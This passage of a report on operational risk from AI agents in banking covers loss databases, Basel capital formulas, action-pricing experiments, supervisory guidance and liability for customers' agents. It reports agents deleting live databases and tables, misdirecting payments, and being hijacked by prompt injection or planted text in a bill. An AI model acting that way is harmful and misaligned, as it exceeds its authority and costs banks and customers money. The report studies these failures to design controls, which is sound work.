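The public entry, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), is misleading in a different way. Its AI-generated summary attributes the loss to a misunderstood request for a donation, but by Pash's account, the agent understood the request and misread its own balance. Somebody who relied on the summary might try to improve how agents read messages, when a cap on each transfer would have prevented nearly all of the loss. However, Pash is the only source for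 the cause, and some traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt.

### When the model has already gone

Vendors replace models within months, but the Basel standard averages losses over ten years. A bank may ask its supervisor to exclude a loss that is no longer relevant, but the Basel Committee wants this to be rare and suggests that the loss first stay in the database for a period, for example three years. Its examples of losses that might be excluded are those from settled lawsuits and from businesses the bank has sold. A bank that replaces its payment model still has an agent paying suppliers, so it would struggle to argue that the old loss is irrelevant.

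Many failures seem to persist after the model that first caused them is replaced. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests, each with a matched version that lacked only the hazard blamed for the harm. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. In the reconstruction of the Replit case, current models wiped the live data about half the time. These figures apply only where the hazard is present, so they are not error rates for ordinary work.

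This suggests that a bank should keep old records rather than delete them. It can test a new model on every recorded failure before using it, whereas it can't rerun a clerk's past mistake under controlled conditions. Wang and colleagues spent between $0.54 and $47 rerunning the whole set on a new model. The bank could then mark the failures that its current agents no longer repeat. Failures caused by a missing limit or an excessive permission should stay unmarked until somebody fixes the limit or permission, whichever model is in use.

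Investigators need logs to reconstruct an incident, but the logs may be deleted before anyone knows they matter. EU law will require firms to keep logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch a slow manipulation of an agent's memory. Vendors may keep logs for less time. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A bank should therefore keep its own logs and freeze them as soon as it suspects a loss. Logs can contain customers' personal data, which is a reason not to keep everything forever.

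### Why near misses go unreported

The Agent Incident Registry shows how rarely accidental near misses become public. It contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, and all but five caused real harm. Harmless failures must be far more common in practice, but a firm that catches a mistake in time has little reason to announce it. Attacks that cause no harm become public more often because security researchers build careers on finding weaknesses. The registry has 285 of their disclosures and demonstrations, and only five involved real harm.

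The law does little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty applies only after harm occurs, so it does not cover a compromised agent that has not yet caused any.

A bank can record near misses more easily for agents than for employees. A clerk who nearly pays the wrong account can keep quiet about it, but a payment system that blocks an agent's payment can record it automatically. Because a strict system may block thousands of harmless requests, the bank could write up only blocked payments that would have cost at least €20,000, plus any group of smaller ones with a common cause, and count the rest. Staff would still have to report near misses that no control caught, such as a wrong payment that an honest supplier sent back.

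Near-miss reports alone also can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which carries the same warning about its own reports. More reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report.

### Fear of liability

A detailed record of an agent's failure is useful to other banks, but also to a customer's lawyer, a regulator or an attacker. Ezell and colleagues observe that firms that develop or run agents have poor incentives to share what they find. Pustozerova and colleagues add that somebody might attack a system just to force its owner to reveal confidential details in the incident report.

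EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names from reports, and avoid punishing those who report. Pustozerova and colleagues think this approach could work for AI. It would suit honest mistakes by staff and engineers better than cases in which a manager ignored alerts for months, and a bank would still owe compensation to customers who lost money.

Anonymous pooling, as at ORX, protects the firm as well as the individual. It also fits banks' existing disclosure rules, because the Basel standard requires larger banks to publish their total annual losses but not to explain each one. Pustozerova and colleagues would go further and replace free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. An exchange for agents could share categories such as "outdated software" and "no transfer limit" with all members, while each bank kept its logs and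 instructions for its own investigators.

Anonymity is weakest when few banks use agents for the same job. If only three banks let agents trade bonds, a €40 million loss on bonds is easy to trace to the bank that reported it. The pool could withhold any category with fewer than five contributors, but this would hide the newest kinds of failure longest, which are the ones other banks most need to know about.

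## Can agent losses be estimated and covered by capital?

A loss database helps a bank prevent repeated mistakes and estimate how much it might lose in a very bad year. Basel II, the rules the Basel Committee published in 2004, let large banks use such estimates to set their own operational risk capital. The Committee has since replaced those internal estimates with a standard formula, and agents cause problems for both approaches.

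### The older method

Most of these banks used loss distribution modelling, which has three steps:

1. **Frequency.** The bank estimates how many losses it suffers in a year, typically with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that losses occur independently at a steady average rate.
2. **Severity.** It fits a second distribution to the sizes of its past losses.
3. **Simulation.** A computer draws a number of losses from the first distribution and a size for each from the second, then adds them up. It repeats this many thousands of times. The bank holds enough capital for the annual total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeds.

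Ten years of records contain little evidence about a one-in-a-thousand year, so the capital estimate depends heavily on how the bank extrapolates. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above €1 million, and the chance that any one of them exceeds €*x* million is *x*^−*a*. The exponent *a* describes how quickly larger losses become rarer. In an extreme year, one loss usually makes up most of the total, so the bank can approximate the capital it needs by the size that a single loss exceeds once in a thousand years. With ten losses a year, one loss in 10,000 is that large, so the bank needs about 10,000^(1/*a*) million euros.

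| Exponent *a* | Approximate capital |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | €4.3 billion |
| 1.2 | €2.2 billion |
| 1.3 | €1.2 billion |

After ten years the bank would have 100 such losses, and the standard error of its estimate of *a* would be about 0.12, so it could not tell which row of the table applied. A single loss could also move the bank from one row to another. If it had estimated *a* at 1.2 and then lost €1 billion, its new estimate would be about 1.12, and its capital would rise from €2.2 billion to about €3.8 billion.

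Banks also chose their own distributions, so two banks with similar losses could calculate very different capital requirements. The Committee concluded that the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare. According to ORX, the Committee proposed a single standardised approach in March 2016 to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk. It finalised the approach in December 2017. The largest US banks still calculate their capital in two ways, one of which uses these internal models.

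### Why copies of one agent break the model

It is reasonable to assume that many staff mistakes are independent, since a clerk who mistypes an amount in Lyon does not make a clerk in Milan more likely to do the same. But copies of one agent share a model, instructions and often documents, so a fault in any of these can affect all the copies at once.

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. The average annual loss is about €10 million whether the copies fail independently or together, but the loss in the worst year in a thousand is very different in the two cases.

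| Source of the risk | Average annual loss | Worst year in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each copy | €10 million | €21 million |
| One fifth from a fault that all copies share | €10 million | €1 billion |
| All from a shared fault | €10 million | €1 billion |

Loss records would probably not reveal the danger in time. If all the risk came from a shared fault, the bank would have a 90% chance of going ten years without any loss from these agents.

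Few real faults would affect every copy equally. For example, the outdated policy that misled the agents deployed by Guda and colleagues caused errors only for customers who no longer needed the extra verification. But shared faults may become more common as banks build agents on common platforms. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the American bank BNY are building agents on one platform. They warn that a compromised tool or an overly broad set of permissions on such a platform would appear in every agent at once, and that assessments of individual agents would not show it. Using models from several vendors would only partly reduce the problem, because the models' errors are also correlated.

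People fail together too, for example when a misleading sales script causes a whole branch network to mis-sell a product. A modeller can treat all the losses from one cause as a single event, as the Basel Committee's rules on loss data already require, and the events may then be independent. However, the size of an event would depend on how many copies of an agent were running, so losses from a year with ten copies are a poor guide to losses in a year with 1,000.

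### The present formula

The current standard avoids simulation. It sets capital as follows:

capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

LC = 15 × average annual operational losses over ten years

- **BIC** is the business indicator component. The business indicator adds up measures of interest and dividends, services, and trading and other financial results. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the next €29 billion by 15% and anything above €30 billion by 18%.
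- **LC**, the loss component, turns the bank's average net losses into a figure that it can compare with the BIC.
- **ILM**, the internal loss multiplier, is 1 when the two components are equal, higher when the LC is larger and lower when it is smaller. Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718.

The Basel Committee gives the example of a bank with a business indicator of €35 billion. Its BIC is €5.37 billion (€0.12 billion + €4.35 billion + €0.90 billion). If the bank loses an average of €358 million a year, its LC is also €5.37 billion and its ILM is 1. Suppose an agent then causes a single loss of €1 billion and nothing else changes.

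| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual losses | €358 million | €458 million |
| LC | €5.37 billion | €6.87 billion |
| ILM | 1 | 1.077 |
| Capital | €5.37 billion | €5.78 billion |

The requirement rises by about €0.41 billion, or 8%, and stays higher until the loss drops out of the ten-year average. The true increase may be slightly larger for the first three years because the business indicator counts operational losses among other operating expenses.

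This is much steadier than the older method, but the formula also responds weakly to repeated failures. If the bank lost an extra €1 billion every year for ten years, its average losses would almost quadruple to €1.36 billion, but its required capital would rise by only 53%. A bank of the same size with no recorded losses would have an ILM of 0.54 and need €2.9 billion of capital.

### What the formula leaves out

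The formula has no term for the number of agents, their authority or how quickly they act. Suppose two banks have the same income and loss history, but one uses agents only to draft emails and the other lets 10,000 agents make payments. Both need the same operational risk capital until the second bank's agents start losing money. If agents bring in more fee income, the requirement may rise whether or not the agents are reliable.

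Spending on agents mostly has no effect on the capital calculation, because administrative and IT costs do not count, even if the bank outsources the IT. Fees for outsourced financial services do count, and a vendor's payment agent could be classed as either IT or a financial service. However, fee expenses affect the result only if they exceed the bank's fee income.

In many countries, past losses do not affect the capital requirement either. ORX's list of national rules shows that Australia and the EU fix the ILM at 1, and that the UK will do the same from January 2027. Capital then equals the BIC, so the €1 billion loss in the example would leave the requirement at €5.37 billion. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore include past losses. India has decided to include them but has not set a date, and South Africa has proposed including them.

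According to ORX's summary, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority gave several reasons for leaving past losses out of the capital calculation. Very large losses are rare and unlike one another, so they predict other large losses poorly. Old losses also become less informative as a bank's business changes. Both arguments are stronger for agents, which have a short history and change with every update. But fixing the internal loss multiplier (ILM) means that a bank with error-prone agents faces no automatic increase in the capital it must hold. The authority prefers to address such differences through requirements it sets for each bank.

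In March 2026, US regulators proposed a single standardised calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Operational risk-weighted assets would equal 12.5 times the BIC (Holland & Knight, 2026). At a capital ratio of 8%, the required capital would therefore equal the BIC, with no multiplier for past losses. The Federal Reserve would adjust the requirement for activities in which it has observed lower operational risk, such as investment management (Federal Reserve, 2026), but the adjustment would depend on the type of business, not on whether people or agents carry it out. The rule is not yet final. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

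### Scenario analysis

A bank can use its own controls to estimate potential agent losses without a history of past losses. Suppose it runs 200 copies of a payment agent, each with a daily limit of €25,000, and would take five days to notice a shared fault. The most it could pay out wrongly is 200 × €25,000 × 5, or €25 million. If it reconciled payments every day and stopped the agents at once, the maximum would be €5 million. The bank already knows the number of copies and their limits, and it can measure its detection time by inserting false payments.

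The probability of a shared fault is much harder to estimate. A fault once in ten years would cost up to €2.5 million a year on average, and one in a hundred years up to €250,000, but a bank with two years' experience of agents can't tell which rate is closer to the true one. A scenario is therefore more useful for judging how large a loss the bank could survive than for calculating an expected cost.

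The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* shows how quickly a loss estimate can come to depend on assumptions. The FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) method multiplies how often a loss occurs by how much it costs. In the institute's example, an agent checks 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. The institute assumes that 0.5% of checks go wrong, that a faulty email costs $50,000–250,000 in legal fees and settlements, and that the expected loss is $6–12 million a year.

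That total is based on 2.5 faulty emails a week, but 0.5% of 500 checks is 2.5 a day. Over 250 working days, 625 faulty emails would cost $31–156 million at the assumed range. Even the corrected figure is probably far too high, because most badly worded emails would not lead to a settlement. The institute then reduces the expected loss to under $50,000, partly by assuming that having a person click "send" on each email brings the risk close to zero. However, testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

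### Failure rates from tests

Tests can replace some of these guesses with measurements. *FinVault* (2026) is a benchmark that gives financial agents 31 simulated jobs based on regulatory cases. The agents must follow explicit compliance rules and can change the databases they work with, so the test measures their actions as well as their text. Its 963 test cases cover 107 vulnerabilities and include prompt injection, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and attacks designed for finance. Some cases are harmless, to check whether defences block legitimate requests.

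In a benchmark from January 2026, attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time on average against leading models and 6.7% of the time against the most robust system. Newer agents may do better, but the large gap suggests that the choice of system matters a great deal.

A success rate of 6.7% does not mean that a bank would lose money on 6.7% of transactions, because most customers are not attackers and the harm from a successful attack depends on the agent's authority. The rate can also make an agent look safer than it is. A fraudster who could try 20 different attacks, each with an independent 6.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 75% of the time, and could then repeat the successful attack on every copy of the agent.

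To estimate losses from attacks, a bank would need to know the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the loss from each success. It would also need to know how often attackers would reuse a working method, and it would need separate tests for ordinary mistakes. A benchmark is more useful for comparing two agents, or the same agent before and after an update, than for deciding how much capital to hold.

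### Risk scores

A bank could instead score each agent on how much it does alone and how easily someone can reverse its actions. Meta has a very simple version of this, which the FAIR Institute recommends. The rule allows an agent no more than two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted material, accessing sensitive systems or data, and changing something or communicating outside the firm. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices, accesses the bank's purchase records and sends payments has all three, so it would need human approval or another reliable check.

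More detailed scores are not necessarily more accurate. Hsu and colleagues' autonomy scale runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4. One of their T4 examples is a system that approves or declines card payments in milliseconds, but only within preset rules. A T3 example is an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and passes difficult ones to a person. The T3 agent might be more dangerous despite its lower tier, because a wrongly closed alert could hide a fraud for months.

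Multiplying a score for autonomy by one for reversibility would also imply too much precision. An agent that scores 12 is not necessarily twice as risky as one that scores 6, and neither number is an amount in euros. Hsu and colleagues record an agent's autonomy, field of work, permitted actions and controls separately instead of combining them into a single score, and one failed safety test blocks approval even if the agent performs well on average. Their approach is a sensible basis for deciding which agents need lower limits or more testing, but a supervisor could not use it to set a capital requirement without adding weights that nobody has yet tested against losses.

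### Pricing each action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes charging each action against a fixed budget before it takes place:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a $500 refund. It has no credentials of its own, so it can't carry out the action directly.
2. Conventional software assigns the action to one of seven classes and looks up a safer alternative. For a large refund, the alternative is a draft that a person has to approve.
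3. The software calculates a reserve, which is a deliberately high estimate of how much more the action could lose than the alternative.
4. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and allows the action once. Otherwise it uses the alternative or asks a person.

The software deducts the full reserve even if nothing goes wrong, so the agent gradually uses up its authority.

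Unlike the older models, this method does not assume that losses are independent. The chance that at least one reserve is too small can't exceed the sum of the chances that each one is. If that sum is 5% or less, there is at least a 95% chance that total reserves will cover total losses, even if many actions go wrong together.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the individual reserves. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and the 5% is spread evenly, each reserve can be too small at most once in 200,000 times. Estimating such rare losses was also the main problem with the older models. Chen has not yet tested whether the reserves are this reliable. If the pricing software underestimates the losses from one kind of action, it will do so for every copy of the agent.

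#### The experiments

Chen applied the method to four kinds of work, mostly by replaying actions that agents had already proposed, and measured how large a budget was needed for the software to allow half of the proposed actions, with riskier actions generally counting for more. The budgets are in the study's own units.

| Work | Material | Budget for half the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
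| Retail service | 30 published agent records | 576 |
| Airline service | 30 published agent records | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs | 6,457 |

The largest budget is 22 times the smallest. Chen attributes the order of the budgets to reversibility, since a shop can often correct a refund, but a deleted database table is gone unless there is a backup. This explanation is plausible, but the losses are synthetic and four examples can't establish a general rule.

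In the refund simulation, pricing worked better than a fixed cap on each action. The cap released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287, while pricing with a budget of 700 released 77% with an average loss of $147. The losses included the cost of wrongly refusing customers, so the software could not do well by blocking everything.

The database results show a weakness in this approach, which is that a larger budget can permit a harmful action without making it any safer. With a budget of 6,250, no agent carried out a destructive action and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, the budget was large enough for the software to let an agent delete a table. Agents took destructive actions in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, not far below the $988–1,226 that the three models averaged without any controls.

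Chen also ran three models live on two database tasks, five times each. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. This confirms that the block works, but not that the prices are right, because deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,400, far more than the budget. With a budget of 6,500, each GPT model wrongly deleted a table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five, so the same budget can lead to different losses with different models.

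#### Splitting a refund

An early version let an agent avoid the reserve by splitting payments. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675, but ten $50 coupons required none, because each was within the limit for small payments. Chen fixed this by adding up what each customer receives over a period. If the total is *E* dollars, the reserve is 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50. Ten coupons now require 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the single refund, and the software checks the whole group before it releases any of them.

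But adding up each customer's payments separately would miss a fault that affects many customers. If an agent wrongly refunded $30 to each of 900 people, none of the refunds would require a reserve. A bank would also need to add up payments across all customers and all copies of the agent.

The budget is also only a software limit on what agents may do, so a bank would still need capital to pay for the losses. The bank could link the budget to its capital by charging each department for the budget its agents use, which would give managers a reason to limit irreversible actions.

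### Insurance

Insurance transfers part of a loss to the insurer and, under the Basel formula, can also reduce the capital requirement afterwards. If an insurer paid €600 million of the €1 billion loss in the earlier example, the net loss would be €400 million. Average losses would rise by €40 million instead of €100 million, and required capital by about €170 million instead of €410 million. The full loss would stay in the calculation until the insurer paid, which could take a long time if the claim were disputed. Where the ILM is fixed at 1, insurance does not affect the requirement.

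A bank and its insurer could easily disagree about whether a policy covers losses caused by an agent. Banks commonly insure against dishonesty by employees, but an agent is not an employee, and it is unclear whether it can be dishonest. Fraud cover might not apply either if no outsider deceived the agent. A bank would need a policy that explicitly covers losses from agents' wrong actions and specifies whether losses from a shared fault count as one claim or many. With a deductible of €1 million per claim, a bank with 900 losses of €30,000 each would recover €26 million if they counted as one claim, but nothing if they counted as 900.

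Insurers also need losses to be reasonably independent, because they use premiums from clients without claims to pay the claims of others. After a faulty update to a widely used model, many insured banks might claim in the same month. An insurer could cap its total exposure to each model, but it would first have to find out which models its clients' agents use.

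## What have financial supervisors said about AI agents?

How supervisors classify AI agents partly determines whether a bank validates an agent like a credit-scoring model, controls it like a payments clerk or tests it like a server. Model validators check whether outputs are accurate, operational risk staff look for what could go wrong in a process, and technology teams test whether a service would survive an outage. In 2026, US supervisors left agents out of their guidance on models, and the OCC later told its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Neither document binds banks, and supervisors elsewhere have classified agents differently.

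### The US guidance on models

Banks use model risk management to validate and monitor quantitative models, such as those that help decide who gets a loan. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 US guidance on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score is one such estimate. To validate a model, a bank examines whether the design makes sense, compares the estimates with what later happened and keeps monitoring the model in use. The agencies also want objective experts to challenge the model and to have enough standing to force changes.

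A footnote in the guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance may cover only part of a single process. For example, an AI agent might collect a loan applicant's documents, use a scoring model to estimate the probability of default, and issue the loan. The guidance would cover the scoring model but not the agent that chose the model's inputs and acted on its output.

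The guidance is advisory, so excluding AI agents from it did not remove a binding rule. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, and they tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies excluded these tools because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework, not because banks had no duty to govern them. The footnote supports this reading. Still, the exclusion left banks without a common reference for testing agents just as they were starting to use them.

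The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. According to Tolomia, by the summer the OCC and the Federal Reserve were also asking about AI in every routine examination, mostly to find out what banks were doing, and were not requiring specific practices.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

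On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, but under the OCC's definition it includes an agent that reads invoices, however accurate the agent is. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and says that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

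The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The table applies each pillar to the agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | It may pay invoices but not edit suppliers' bank details |
| Risk | What happens if an action is wrong | How much it could misdirect, and whether the bank could get the money back |
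| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Payment limits and human approval of large invoices |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | The head of supplier payments receives reports on errors |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep critical work going | Staff can stop the agent and pay suppliers without it |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | The bank repeats its tests after each vendor update |

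#### Risk tiers

The OCC also illustrates how a bank could sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. The bank may base the tiers on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much of the decision it has handed to the AI) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, and in the OCC's example a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

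The same model can therefore belong in different tiers. If it drafts payment orders and a person checks each one, the bank has delegated little to it. If the bank removes the check and lets the agent pay up to €10,000 at a time, the risk rises. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank could also consider whether it can reverse the agent's actions, how broad the agent's permissions are and which other systems depend on the agent.

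This avoids a weakness of Hsu and colleagues' scale, which ranks agents only by autonomy and so can put a more dangerous agent in a lower tier.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. On-the-loop oversight counts only if the person can intervene in practice. Someone monitoring an agent that makes 400 payments an hour may have little ability to do so, with nine seconds for each payment.

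#### Legal status

The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of super intelligence is for examiners. It creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But existing laws still apply, and Morrison Foerster points out that the framework indicates what examiners may consider. A sensible bank would prepare to answer questions on those points.

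The framework is weakest on agents as a group. The OCC says it does not mean to imply that banks must assess their AI risk in aggregate, across the whole bank. Yet the April guidance recommends such an assessment for ordinary models, including those that rely on the same data or assumptions. Copies of one agent usually share much more than data and assumptions.

### What other supervisors have done

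**The UK** could treat many agents as models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, define a model more broadly than the US agencies do, because they include models with qualitative output. A language model that decides whether a document is an invoice or a credit note could qualify. The principles are expectations, not binding rules, and they apply to banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models. Under Britain's binding accountability rules, regulators can discipline senior managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, and handing the work to an agent does not obviously change that.

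**The EU** has binding rules, but they split an agent's failures across several categories. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage technology risk, test their systems, report major incidents and track their technology vendors. It was not written for agents, but it covers them because they are software. The Act suits a vendor outage well but is less suited to the mistaken €40,000 payment, because every system was available and secure when the agent misread the credit note.

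The EU's AI Act separately classifies AI by use. Its high-risk list includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, but not agents that pay suppliers. A European bank could therefore have a lending agent that falls under the high-risk rules and a payment agent that doesn't, with both subject to the resilience rules. The bank would record the loss from a wrong payment under the EU's taxonomy of operational risk events.

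**Singapore** has moved furthest towards a separate risk category for AI. In November 2025 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The guidelines explicitly cover AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Guidelines in Singapore are not legally binding, but the authority considers a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. The OCC prefers to look at consequences rather than complexity, and consequences seem the better guide for payments, since a simple agent with a large limit can lose more than a complex one with a small limit.

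The **Dubai** Financial Services Authority covers AI agents and the most advanced AI models in a separate document. Much of its advice, such as that on recovery and shared models, belongs under technology resilience.

**The Financial Stability Board** monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries but cannot make binding rules. In November 2024 it identified four main weaknesses that AI could worsen: dependence on a few vendors, similar behaviour across markets, cyberattacks, and poor models, data and governance. The Basel event types do not cover the first two.

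*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people with knowledge of the matter who said in October 2026 that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

### Are the existing categories enough?

#### The case for using them with more discipline

*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, by Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework is based on a similar view. Banks' lobbyists also see value in the older methods, although they might have been expected to welcome any exclusion from guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* calls the core principles of model risk management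 a good starting point for agents, because those principles already cover testing before use, monitoring during use and planning for failure.

The history of rogue trading supports this side of the argument. Barings, Société Générale and UBS already had a category for what happened to them, but people failed to act on warnings. At Société Générale, a new category called "AI risk" would not have made anyone ask Kerviel's counterparty whether a trade existed.

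A separate category for AI risk could leave some agents unmonitored. If a bank sets up an AI risk team, that team and the head of supplier payments may each assume the other is watching the payment agent. The OCC avoids this by telling examiners to look at how AI changes operational, credit and compliance risk, each of which already has an owner.

#### The case that agents need something new

Critics reply that discipline does not help if the bank examines the wrong thing. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's guide for banks that run agents, accepts that much of the April guidance applies to agents, including defined roles, policies and independent audit. The guide says the difficulty is validation, because an agent produces actions instead of estimates, and the bank needs to know whether each action is "authorized, reversible and bounded".

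The problem is greater when an agent takes several actions in a row. Suppose a bank lets an agent maintain its list of suppliers as well as pay them:

1. The agent finds records for Meyer GmbH and Meier GmbH, and merges them as duplicates.
2. It keeps the more recent bank details, which belong to Meier.
3. It receives an invoice from Meyer for €18,000 and matches it correctly to a purchase order.
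4. It pays the €18,000 to Meier.

Only the first step was a mistake, and it looked like tidying. A validator who tested how well the agent reads invoices would have found nothing wrong. In the payment system, the supplier would have appeared approved, the order valid and the amount within the limit. Afterwards the bank could file the loss as an execution error, but that label does not record the order of events. The bank also does not have to include the loss in its Basel loss data, because €18,000 is too small.

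A bank cannot test every possible sequence of an agent's actions. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of eight steps has 100 million possible tool sequences, even before accounting for differences in the documents' contents. A bank that runs 3,000 tests will try at most 0.003% of them.

#### How far each side is right

Defenders of the existing categories fairly reply that employees can also do things in any order, and that banks have never tested every order. Banks instead limit the outcome. A cap on daily payments works however the agent arrived at the payment. Segregation of duties also restricts sequences, because it prevents one party from carrying out a series of steps that would each be harmless alone. It would have stopped the agent from both merging the records and paying the invoice.

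But if a second agent made the payment and used the merged list without checking it, the money would still go to Meier. The critics are right that testing each step or each agent separately can miss this error.

The April guidance is also broader than the critics suggest. It notes that a sound model can carry high risk if somebody misuses it, and it recommends examining how models interact. A bank could apply both ideas to agents without waiting for supervisors to extend the guidance.

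Operational risk is probably the best main heading because it covers the whole process, from the arrival of an invoice to the recovery of a wrong payment. Model validation can then test the parts that produce estimates or read documents, and technology teams can prepare for outages. Banks need to add a test of complete tasks, in which staff give the agent realistic work and check where the money ended up. This new kind of test does not require a new category of risk, because the event types were only meant to sort losses and a bank can record the sequence of actions in the description of the cause.

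This arrangement's weakness is that it spreads the work across many departments. American Banker lists records management, procurement, legal, internal audit, risk and compliance among the departments that must adapt to machines that "act without being asked". When six departments share a problem, there may be no one responsible for the result, so the agent's named owner matters more under this approach than under a new category.

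In September, before the OCC published its framework, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

### Customers' own agents

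A bank can limit, test and switch off its own agents, but not an agent that a customer has chosen, which it may not know is there. If a customer gives an agent their account password, the agent's login can look much like the customer's. The OCC's framework touches on such agents under resilience, suggesting that a bank's plans may cover outside agents that use its channels.

In October 2026 large US banks tried to block these agents. Bank of America said its restriction would last until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved, according to Albu. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley also imposed restrictions. Beliūnas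 adds that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design official access for Meta. This suggests that these banks object less to agents themselves than to agents whose terms of access they did not set.

A ban on AI agents is hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks detected agents entering customers' accounts, and even attempting transactions, in breach of the banks' policies. Banks also have a legitimate reason to worry about automated logins, because they cannot easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's. The OCC warned in May that AI was helping criminals commit fraud faster and letting less skilled people carry out attacks (as reported in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, 2026).

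#### Who bears the loss?

In the US, consumers' liability for an agent's transfers depends largely on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, which limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. But if the customer gave somebody the means to use the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them, even if the person exceeds what the customer allowed. Beliūnas argues that sharing a password with an agent shifts the loss to the customer in this way.

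Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an electricity bill of $140, and $1,400 leaves the account. The table shows how the cause could affect the outcome.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the bill | The customer, who gave it access | Nothing |
| A thief stole the customer's password and made the payment | The bank, apart from at most $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it | External fraud |
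| Planted text in the bill made the agent pay a fraudster | Unclear | External fraud if the bank pays, otherwise nothing |

In the third case, the bank could argue that the customer gave the agent access and the agent exceeded its instructions. The customer could reply that a fraudster caused the payment by deception. The customer could also point out that Regulation E refers to giving access to a "person", which means a human being or an organisation, not an agent. The bank might then answer that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent. The rule was written with relatives, colleagues and thieves in mind and does not clearly settle the matter.

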